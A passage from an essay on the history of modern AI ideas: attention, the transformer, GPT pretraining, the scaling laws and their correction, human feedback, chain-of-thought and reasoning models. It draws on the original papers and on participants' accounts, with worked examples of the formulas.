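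His first idea used two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation. He took it from a model by Alex Graves, but it didn't suit translation well and was too complex to finish before the internship ended. He then tried moving both cursors in step, so that the decoder consulted roughly the fifth source word when writing the fifth word of the translation. He found this inelegant, but it worked, probably because English and French mostly have similar word order. It would have struggled with a phrase like "European Economic Area", which French reverses to *zone économique européenne*.

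Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He remembers that translation exercises at school partly inspired this, because a translator's gaze moves back and forth between the two texts. In the resulting design, the encoder keeps a separate vector for every source word, so the amount of stored information now grows with the length of the sentence. Each vector also reflects the words on either side. Before the decoder writes each new word, a small network scores each vector by comparing it with the decoder's current state. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the vectors.

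Bahdanau says that attention "worked great from the very first try". His model ran on one GPU, and the team rushed to publish because Sutskever and colleagues at Google were ahead with a huge recurrent network running on eight.

Bahdanau and colleagues measured their results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. They trained both kinds of neural translator on the same data with the same procedure. Because the translators' vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most frequent words in each language, they also reported scores for sentences without unknown words.

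| English-to-French system | All test sentences | No unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Soft search | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Soft search, trained for longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses, a conventional phrase-based system | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The conventional system still translated ordinary text better. But the neural translator's quality no longer fell as sentences got longer, even at 50 words or more. This is what the team should have seen if the fixed vector had been the problem. A soft-search network trained only on sentences of up to 30 words also beat a fixed-vector network trained on sentences of up to 50.

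In a separate account to Turing Post, Bengio compared a fixed-vector translator to someone who reads a whole book in French and then writes it out in English from memory. People look back at one or a few words at a time, so he wanted the network to be able to do that. The looking back had to be "soft" so that gradient descent could train the network. If the network picked a single word, a tiny change in its weights would usually leave the choice unchanged, so there would be no slope to follow. When it spreads a fixed amount of attention over all the words, every small change in the weights changes the result a little.

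The word "attention" came from Bengio. Bahdanau had called the system RNNSearch, and he remembers Bengio adding "attention" to the paper's conclusion in one of the last drafts. In fact the word appears on the fourth page, in the description of the decoder. The slip is trivial, but it is a reason for some caution about the other details he remembers, including the first try. They also differ on where the idea came from. Bengio says the group knew of earlier vision research, such as a 2010 paper by Hugo Larochelle and Hinton on attending to parts of an image. Bahdanau says earlier work in cognitive science did not influence the idea. Perhaps each is describing his own route to it, since Bahdanau was an intern and may not have read everything that Bengio, his supervisor, had.

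Bahdanau tried or sketched only three designs, which was hardly a search. He gave up the first because it was too complex and the second because he disliked it. The third came from an analogy with how people translate. The laboratory had already measured the problem with long sentences, so the stated reason for attention came before the test of it. By the definition used so far, attention was an insight. It was quick to implement, but only because he and Cho had already spent months getting an ordinary recurrent translator to work. Bahdanau thinks somebody was bound to find it, and Schmidhuber claims a version from 1992.

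Attention was less necessary than Bengio's comparison with a book implies. Sutskever's group got close to the best conventional results with a fixed vector and a much larger network. Attention let a small laboratory do about as well with far less hardware, which may be why others adopted it so readily. By 2017 it was a standard part of good translation systems, nearly always attached to a recurrent network.

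### The formula, worked by hand

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which uses attention without the recurrent network. They wrote their version of attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

The network multiplies each word's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information to look for in other words, the key is compared with other words' queries, and the value is what the word contributes, in proportion to the weight it gets. Q, K and V are matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of components in each key. In Bahdanau's system, the decoder's state served as the query, and each source word's vector served as both key and value.

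In a simplified example with invented numbers, the word "bank" in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" can attend only to "river", itself and "arrived". Its query is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |
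| arrived | (1, 0, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The dot product in the third column multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so for "river" it is 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 4. Softmax takes the exponential of each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, 11.11. The output is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (5, 5) + 0.09 × (0, 0), or about (7.9, 1.2). If the first number stood for watersides and the second for money, "bank" would have gone from an even split to meaning mostly the side of a river. In a real network the individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

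Without the division by √d, "river" would have received 0.87 of the weight. The effect is much stronger at realistic vector sizes. If the entries of the query and key are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d, so with 64 entries its magnitude is typically around 8. A key that scores 8 more than another gets about 3,000 times its weight. Softmax's output then barely changes when the scores change, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Dividing by √64 brings the typical score back to about 1.

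This small correction came from both search and argument. Vaswani and colleagues cite *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, by Denny Britz and others, for the finding that plain dot products did worse than Bahdanau's scoring network when the vectors were long. They suspected that large dot products were the cause, so they scaled them down. They wanted to keep dot products because computers can calculate them very quickly using matrix multiplication.

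### Training without recurrence

A recurrent network computes each state from the current input and the previous state, hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), so it has to process a 50-word sentence in 50 consecutive steps. This leaves a GPU little to do at any one time. Engineers gave it more to do by training on many sentences together, but memory limited how many. Noam Shazeer, who worked on recurrent networks at Google, explains in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that when a chip multiplies a single vector by a matrix of weights, it spends 99 percent of the time fetching the weights from memory. The chip has to use each weight on many examples to make fetching it worthwhile.

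In a 50-word sentence, an attention layer compares each word with every word, including itself, which takes 2,500 dot products. None of these depends on another, so they can all be computed at the same time in a single matrix multiplication, QKᵀ. The layers still run in order, but there are only six in the encoder and six in the decoder, however long the sentence is.

The decoder must predict each word of the translation from only the words before it. During training the correct translation is already known, so the program can feed in all of it and hide the later words from each position by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The network then learns from every position at once. When it translates new text, it still has to write one word at a time, because each prediction depends on the words already written.

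Jakob Uszkoreit, the Google engineer who proposed replacing recurrence, also had a linguistic reason for doing so. In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) explained that connections between words are harder for a network to learn when they take more steps. A recurrent network has to carry "bank" through every intervening word before it reaches "river", while attention connects any two words in one step.

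Other groups had also tried to reduce the number of consecutive steps. ByteNet and ConvS2S, translation models from 2016 and 2017, replaced recurrence with convolution, the sliding grids of weights used in AlexNet. This allowed parallel training, but connecting words farther apart still took more layers. The drawback of recurrence was therefore well known by 2017, and Uszkoreit's distinctive contribution was his choice of replacement.

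A drawback of attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. "Attention Is All You Need" gives approximate counts of n²d operations for a layer of attention and nd² for a recurrent layer, where n is the number of words and d is the length of their vectors. With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs about 1.3 million operations and recurrence about 13 million. With 5,000 words, attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence. Bahdanau and colleagues had warned in 2014 that scoring every pair of words might limit their method to tasks with short inputs, like translation.

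### How eight people built it

A note on the first page of the 2017 paper gives the eight authors equal credit, in random order, and describes what each did more clearly than most papers do. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, in which the words of one sentence attend to each other, and started the project. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the way of representing word positions. Niki Parmar built, tuned and tested "countless model variants". Llion Jones tried further variants and wrote the initial code. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced that code with a new software library, which greatly improved the results and sped up the research.

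Uszkoreit already had some evidence when he made the proposal. The paper says that people used attention with a recurrent network "in all but a few cases", and the exception it cites is a 2016 model that Uszkoreit co-authored. That earlier model is better evidence of his reasons than the blog post, which he wrote after the transformer had succeeded.

Steven Levy (2024), in *Wired*'s *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI*, reports that colleagues were skeptical of the plan to throw out the existing architectures, as was Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist. In Levy's account, the first versions of the transformer did about as well as LSTMs, and the project had stalled at that level when Shazeer joined.

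Shazeer told The Batch that he happened to overhear colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention, and was keen at once because he was already frustrated with how badly LSTMs used the hardware. Levy says that Shazeer then wrote his own version of the code, and that its results prompted a rush to finish the paper. If this is right, the main idea on its own only matched the old method, much as Krizhevsky's network did after its first six months.

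Two of Shazeer's additions dealt with side effects of dropping recurrence. The first side effect was that a word may need different information from its verb and from a distant noun, but a single weighted average mixes the two. Multi-head attention runs eight smaller attention operations side by side, with vectors of 64 numbers instead of 512, and joins the results, for about the same total computation as one full-size operation. The second side effect was that attention ignores word order, so it would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same. The team added to each word's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on its position. They chose this pattern because they thought it would help the network attend to words at a given distance. They may have been right, but position vectors learned from data scored almost exactly as well.

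The team borrowed much of the rest. Each layer adds its input back to its output, a method that made very deep image networks trainable in 2015, and then rescales the result with a technique from 2016. The team also used dropout and Adam, a standard version of gradient descent. The title also exaggerates a little, because after attention each layer passes every word through an ordinary two-step network with rectified linear units. In the encoder, these networks have about twice as many weights as the attention.

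The title "Attention Is All You Need" came from an experiment. According to NVIDIA's account of a 2024 panel with seven of the authors, Jones recalled that the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and it got better. Uszkoreit's proposal came first, but the team learned how little the model needed besides attention by taking things out. Parmar, who had done much of the tuning, was the only author missing from the panel, so this best-known public retelling probably underrepresents that work.

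### The variants and the scores

The paper's table of variants lists the base model, a larger one and 18 versions that each change one aspect of the base model. The team scored them on English-to-German translation, using sentences that were in neither the training data nor the final test.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base model: six layers, eight heads | 25.8 |
| One head | 24.9 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 |
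| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers | 23.7 |
| Eight layers | 25.5 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned positions | 25.7 |
| Feed-forward networks twice as wide | 26.2 |
| Big model | 26.4 |

No single setting made an enormous difference. Using several heads instead of one added 0.9 points, less than dropout did, and 16 heads did as well as eight. The table has only one score per version, so the gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 may be noise. None of the versions puts recurrence back, which would have been the most interesting comparison. The team could only compare the transformer with other people's recurrent systems, which differed from it in many ways.

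Training the base model took 12 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, compared with five or six days for AlexNet. At 12 hours each, eighteen versions would take about nine days on one machine, so the new design's quick training also made it faster to improve.

The next table gives training compute as the number of arithmetic operations, which Vaswani and colleagues estimated from the training time, the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip.

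| System | English–German BLEU | Training compute | English–French BLEU | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat every earlier system at translating into German, including ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. It used about a sixth of the compute of the best earlier single model, which Shazeer had helped to build. For French, the base model lost to every earlier system, and only the big transformer did well. The big model's French score is uncertain, because the paper gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in its discussion. The lower score would still beat every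 earlier single model but not the best ensembles.

The team also tried the transformer on parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They changed few settings, and it still beat most of the specialised systems. A design merely well tuned for translation would probably have done worse.

### Idea, tuning and recognition

We don't know how many transformers the team tried, because the unpublished ones are described only as "countless". The decision to drop recurrence came from an argument about hardware and connecting distant words. So did the corrections for scaling, blurring and word order come from arguments, though experiments probably prompted some of these corrections. The team chose the number of heads, the width of the layers and the amount of dropout by testing, and a program could have tested those settings about as well as Parmar did. I wouldn't call any of this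 systematic search, though, because people seem to have chosen the variants themselves.

The authors' reasons for the transformer applied better to translation than to what came later. Vaswani recalls in USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023) that when he started in 2016 he wanted one model for every kind of data, and Gomez told the 2024 panel that they had this ambition from the beginning. The 2017 paper partly supports them, because its conclusion includes plans for images, audio and video. But all its experiments are on text, and its arguments are about speed and connecting words that are far apart.

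In a reply to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Turing Post quotes, Bahdanau wrote that he had not had the foresight to see that attention could be the core operation by which a network builds its representations. He had used it to connect two recurrent networks, not to replace them. When he read the transformer paper, he immediately told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead. He had invented this earlier use of attention and understood the mechanism as well as anyone, but he needed about three years and another group's results to see that it could replace recurrence.

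Polosukhin told NBC Chicago that Google Translate improved massively when it began using transformers in 2018, but that broad public use came only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jones argued at the panel, according to VentureBeat, that the transformer is probably no longer the best design available, but that a successor now has to be "clearly, obviously better" before the field will adopt it. Gomez added that people also have to get excited about a new architecture. In 2017, the transformer's translation scores and short training times gave people reason for excitement. Shazeer was surprised that a transformer trained once at great expense could then be adapted cheaply to many other kinds of problems, which the paper had not tested.

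## Pretraining, scaling laws and reasoning models, from their papers and participants

Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer on sentences that people had already translated. Few other language tasks have so many ready-made answers. A model that predicts the next word of ordinary text doesn't need people to supply the answers, because the text already contains the next word. Bengio's 2003 network was trained on this task too, and Gundersen sees no conceptual difference between that way of training and today's. In 2017 nobody knew whether a model that only predicted text would learn anything else useful.

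Most researchers were betting on a different approach. Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, calls it the "tabula rasa" bet in a written debate with Burry and colleagues, *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* The idea was to train a blank agent on harder and harder tasks until it became generally capable. DeepMind and OpenAI both trained agents this way to play games such as StarCraft and Dota 2. The agents became superhuman at the games, but their skill did not extend beyond them. Clark's account is more credible because he includes his own employer among those who bet wrong.

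### Sentiment in product reviews

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI published a contrasting result in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Other researchers had trained networks on novels without labels and then used the networks' internal numbers to classify sentences, but networks trained directly on the classification task did better. Radford and colleagues suggested that the networks trained on novels were too small, and that novels have little in common with text such as reviews of consumer goods. So they trained a large network on 82 million Amazon reviews, chosen to match the text in the test.

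The network was a kind of LSTM that read one character at a time and predicted the next. A wide search at full size would have taken too much computation, so the group compared smaller candidates after a single pass through the data. The design they picked took a month to train on four GPUs. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's 4,096 internal units to separate positive from negative sentences in film reviews. The classifier got 91.8 percent right on a standard test, compared with 90.2 percent for the best earlier system, which combined 30 models.

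The group made their best-known finding afterwards, when they looked into why the classifier was using surprisingly few of the units and found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. In OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they wrote that they were "very surprised" by this. On another set of film reviews, that unit alone was 92.3 percent accurate, compared with 92.9 percent for all 4,096 together. Fixing the unit at one extreme or the other made the network write positive or negative reviews.

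They had therefore predicted a useful representation and given a reason for it, but had not predicted its form. The network also performed much worse on text unlike product reviews, and the group proposed trying a broader collection. According to the Wikipedia article *Alec Radford*, Sutskever began to think that a model trained on more varied language could map far more structures of meaning. One researcher's history, *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, calls the 2017 network "GPT-0".

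### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Radford next tried the transformer. According to Erin Neil in *The New Yorker*, he trained one on about 7,000 unpublished books, mostly romance, adventure and the like. In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues argued in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that because unlabelled text is abundant and labelled examples are scarce, a model should learn from the text first and then adjust to the examples. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had already done this with a recurrent network in 2015. The new model, now known as GPT-1, scored 72.8 on a collection of language tests, beating the previous record of 68.9. The group's ablations, which are more informative than the record, showed that leaving out pretraining lowered the average score by about 15 points and replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered it by about 6.

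GPT-2, in February 2019, dropped the second stage. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model that learned only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, yet could answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way. To get a summary, the researchers typed "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. They had argued that to predict text well, a model has to learn the tasks that occur in it. This approach redefined a task as a piece of text to complete.

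GPT-3, released in 2020, differed from GPT-2 mainly in size. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen calls GPT-3 the "crucial test" of scaling and says it would have been unimpressive if scaling had been bogus. He also remembers people dismissing it because it didn't set records. His memory isn't perfect, since he wrongly credits GPT-1 with the sentiment unit, but scaling could have failed the test he describes.

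### The Big Blob of Compute

Some people at OpenAI expected this outcome. Dario Amodei, who worked there and now runs Anthropic, wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled arguing that clever new methods matter little compared with about seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two techniques for keeping the numbers inside the network stable. The objective could be predicting text or reaching a goal, so the memo covered game-playing agents as well as language models. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" later made much the same case.

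Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but he also says that GPT-1 "had just come out", which would date the memo to June 2018 or later. He may have meant that GPT-1 had come out inside the company, because he remembers Radford working on it in 2017. The memo is a forecast of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on either date, but it could be a forecast of GPT-1 only if it was written in 2017. A dated copy would show which date is right.

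### Measuring the effect of scale

The memo said that scale mattered, but not by how much. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, with guidance from Amodei, measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model's loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the test text. A model that typically gives the right token a 5 percent chance has a loss of about 3.

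With enough data, the loss followed a power law,

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the size of the model. Halving the loss would therefore take about 9,000 times as many parameters. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line, so people could train small models and extend the line to predict a large one. Data and compute had similar laws. The network's shape hardly mattered: the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

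Kaplan and colleagues systematically trained many models to measure how loss changes with scale, rather than to find the best model. The resulting curve gave other people less reason to search for better model shapes and a strong reason to buy more chips. Clark thinks a few people bet correctly on general-purpose systems because they combined the transformer with these scaling laws.

### One budget under two rules

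A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The usual approximation for training compute is

C = 6ND,

where D is the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, which makes two operations. Backpropagation takes about twice as many, so the total is six. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 3 × 10²³ operations.

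Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size, N, grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training text, D, as C^0.27, where C is compute. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that both should grow as about C^0.5, or 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

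Hoffmann's group at DeepMind compared the two rules at 10²¹ operations. The first two rows below use the sizes they calculated. The last two use each rule's exponents to extend it to the compute budget of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had already trained.

| Budget (operations) | Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2020 | 4.68 billion | 36 billion | 7.6 |
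| 10²¹ | 2022 | 2.86 billion | 58 billion | 20 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 2020 | about 480 billion | about 200 billion | 0.4 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 2022 | about 69 billion | about 1.4 trillion | 20 |

At the smaller budget, they trained a model close to each recommended size, and the smaller one performed better. They then used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60 percent. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser and a few other improvements, so the comparison at the smaller budget is the cleaner test.

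The 2022 rule came from more than 400 training runs, which the group analysed in three ways. In the easiest to picture, they set nine fixed compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving every model as much text as the budget allowed. The smallest models had high losses because of their size and the largest because they saw too little text, so plotting loss against size gave a valley with the best size at the bottom. A line through the lowest points of the nine valleys gave an exponent of 0.49 for the growth of the best model size with compute.

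Another method fitted a formula to all the runs:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. For Gopher the second and third terms are about 0.05 and 0.22, so the shortage of text added far more loss than the shortage of parameters. For Chinchilla they are 0.09 and 0.14, which is a lower total. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, questioned these constants and their very narrow confidence intervals. The refitted constants bring this method closer to the other two, changing the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51.

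### How the 2020 rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to how Kaplan's group had scheduled the step size, which developers usually shrink as training goes on. Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through, the steps were still large and the loss was higher than it would have been under a shorter schedule.

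Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by rebuilding the 2020 setup and correcting it one piece at a time, in more than 900 runs. They started with the unadjusted exponent, which was 0.88 in the original paper before Kaplan's group adjusted it for batch size.

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
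| Also count the compute in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also shrink the step size to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without shrinking the step size | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a model with six layers before it and vectors of 512 numbers, those six layers hold about 19 million parameters, and the output layer's table for 50,000 tokens holds another 26 million. In a model the size of GPT-3, the table is negligible. The warm-up, an initial period in which the step size rises from near zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens in 2020, which was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. The small models also processed half a million tokens per weight update, so they received only a few hundred updates. The last row shows that the result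 reaches 0.50 without any reduction in step size, which rules out Hoffmann's explanation as the main one.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. When they trained five tiny models, they got an exponent of 0.49 by counting every parameter and 0.74 by leaving out the vocabulary table. The two papers disagree about how much the other causes matter, but both reject the step-size explanation. Kaplan's group had left out the table on purpose because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws", and the neater graph helped to hide the mistake.

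All these errors are largest in small models, so they tilted the fitted line. The two rules recommend the same size, about a billion parameters, at roughly 10²⁰ operations. Kaplan's largest models were about that big, and the rules clearly disagree only at larger sizes. According to Porian and colleagues, the 2020 rule had influenced GPT-3's size. GPT-3 worked impressively, but it couldn't reveal the problem because nobody had spent the same money training a smaller model on more text. To see the error, somebody had to train models of many sizes for many lengths of time, including sizes where the rules disagreed.

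With hindsight, the diagnosis was cheap. Porian and colleagues used no model with more than about 900 million parameters, and Pearce and Song none with more than 5 million. There had also been hints. Kaplan's group noted that a 2017 study had found that data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of their own result. (Branwen thinks that study, from Baidu, should have been the paper of the year, but says people were too busy discussing transformers and game-playing programs.)

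Kaplan's formulas also contradicted each other. One had the loss falling with compute as C^−0.050, and the other had it falling with data as D^−0.095. If D grows as C^0.27, the second becomes about C^−0.026, so at some point the model would do better than its data allowed. The group guessed that this point, around 9 × 10²³ operations, might be where a model had learned everything it could from text. They thought it was many orders of magnitude away, but Chinchilla's compute budget was already two-thirds of it. If D grows as C^0.5 instead, the second exponent becomes −0.048 and the contradiction almost disappears. The group had explained the contradiction as a fact about language, but it was an anomaly in Kuhn's sense.

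How much compute the correction saves depends on the budget, according to a formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Developers no longer follow the corrected rule exactly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for much longer is cheaper to run.

### Human feedback

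A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily helpful. GPT-3 might answer a question with more questions, as many web pages do. The usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came from the research on agents that Clark describes. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed its modern form in 2017, because people can often recognise good behaviour when they can't write a formula for it. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips was better.

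A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the reward model scores one attempt a point higher than another, there is a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer it. The robot then trains to get high scores from the reward model, so people don't have to judge every attempt. OpenAI later applied the method to text. In 2022 its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

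The researchers had therefore proposed the method and the reason for it years before its main use. They noticed some of its effects only later, such as the 2022 models' ability to follow instructions in languages that hardly appeared in the feedback data. ChatGPT used the same approach, and people who had worked on it told *MIT Technology Review* that the chatbot's popularity surprised them.

### Chains of thought and checkable answers

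Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the method in January 2022. With eight worked examples in the prompt, a model with 540 billion parameters solved 57 percent of a set of school maths problems, up from 18 percent. They had reason to expect some benefit, because people solve such problems in steps and a longer answer gives the model more computation to use. They learned from testing that small models gained little or nothing.

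A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues left out the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. On another arithmetic test this raised the score from 18 to 79 percent. They chose the phrase through a very small search, comparing a list of phrases and keeping the best. Nobody had trained the model to respond to that phrase. The ability was a by-product of its earlier training, and people discovered it by trying things.

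The next idea was to reward reasoning that led to right answers. In a version published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, a model wrote out solutions and then trained on the ones that reached the correct result. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had taught to reason at length using reinforcement learning. o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in a hard American school competition, compared with 12 percent for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to reason. OpenAI gave few details of the training and hid the raw reasoning from users.

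The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. Its researchers gave a pretrained model problems with checkable answers but no human-written solutions. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a simple program rewarded the correct ones. The researchers subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right and each earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer gets a value of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. Training on these values made right answers more likely. The model, R1-Zero, went from 16 to 71 percent on the same competition.

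DeepSeek's researchers had proposed in advance that such rewards might be enough. They then noticed that the answers were getting longer and that the model had started to go back and check its work. They presented this behavior as emerging from the rewards, but other researchers soon found similar self-checking in the pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning. The rewards probably strengthened an existing behavior. R1-Zero also mixed languages in its reasoning, so the team added some written examples and further rounds of training to make the released model, R1.

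Unusually, they also reported what failed. They had tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately and using the kind of tree search that Go programs use, but neither worked well enough to keep. Clark describes the return of agents as coming full circle, since developers now start them from pretrained models. The bet of 2017 seems more premature than mistaken, because reinforcement learning needed a better starting point than a blank agent.

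### Research, scaling and research again

In November 2025 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research to follow, because he thought making models a hundred times bigger would still help but wouldn't transform what they can do.

Amodei sees no such break. He told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining was still bringing gains and that reinforcement learning was now scaling in the same way on a wide variety of tasks. He grants that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of tokens, far more words than any person sees, but he guesses that it won't matter much. Both men have a stake in being right, since Sutskever's company depends on new ideas and Amodei's on very large amounts of compute.

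Sutskever's dates are also hard to defend as a history of ideas. Chain-of-thought prompting, the Chinchilla correction and R1 all fall within the supposed age of scaling, while AlexNet, which opened the first age of research, came partly from his own expectation that scale would improve results. His periods better describe where the leading companies invested.

### Credit at each stage

Pretraining began with one insight, or perhaps two. The OpenAI group had reasons to think that predicting text would teach a model other things, and later that a task could itself be written as text. Most of the parts came from other people, and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was largely engineering at a greater scale. The scaling laws and their correction both came from systematic measurement, but researchers had to judge what to count, and two years passed before measurements overturned that judgement. Human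 feedback was an insight whose main use came much later. Chain-of-thought prompting was partly an insight and partly a discovery about models that already existed.

Reasoning models are the hardest to judge. The central idea was public by 2022, but outsiders don't know how OpenAI made it work. They couldn't distinguish a large automated sweep over training methods from a few researchers with good hunches. Branwen believes that papers in general present "a nice sounding story" and leave out the trial and error. DeepSeek's list of failures is an example of what papers usually omit, but it covers only one company and only the attempts that the company chose to mention.

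The public record had been getting less detailed since at least March 2023, when OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, training data and training method. In 2025, even Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, cited "what people say on Twitter" as his source on how companies divide their compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

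## Earlier inventions and late adoption

Participants can explain why they tried an idea, but not whether someone else would have had it without them. Independent discoveries are better evidence of that. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. *How common is independent discovery?* gives the familiar example of the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents at almost the same time.

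Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, stated the usual inference that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. On this view, if several people reach an idea independently, it depended less on any one mind and more on those conditions. Merton added that people, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, had been rediscovering this theory for at least a century and a half.

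Even so, whether a discovery is "almost inevitable" depends on how many people are trying to make it. Suppose 300 people work on a problem and each has a 1 percent chance of solving it within ten years. On average three will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. With only 30 people, that chance falls to 26 percent. Merton acknowledged that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed.

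Repeated discovery is also weak evidence about how an idea was found, because three people who found the same thing might all have had the same insight or all have run the same kind of search.

### Backpropagation

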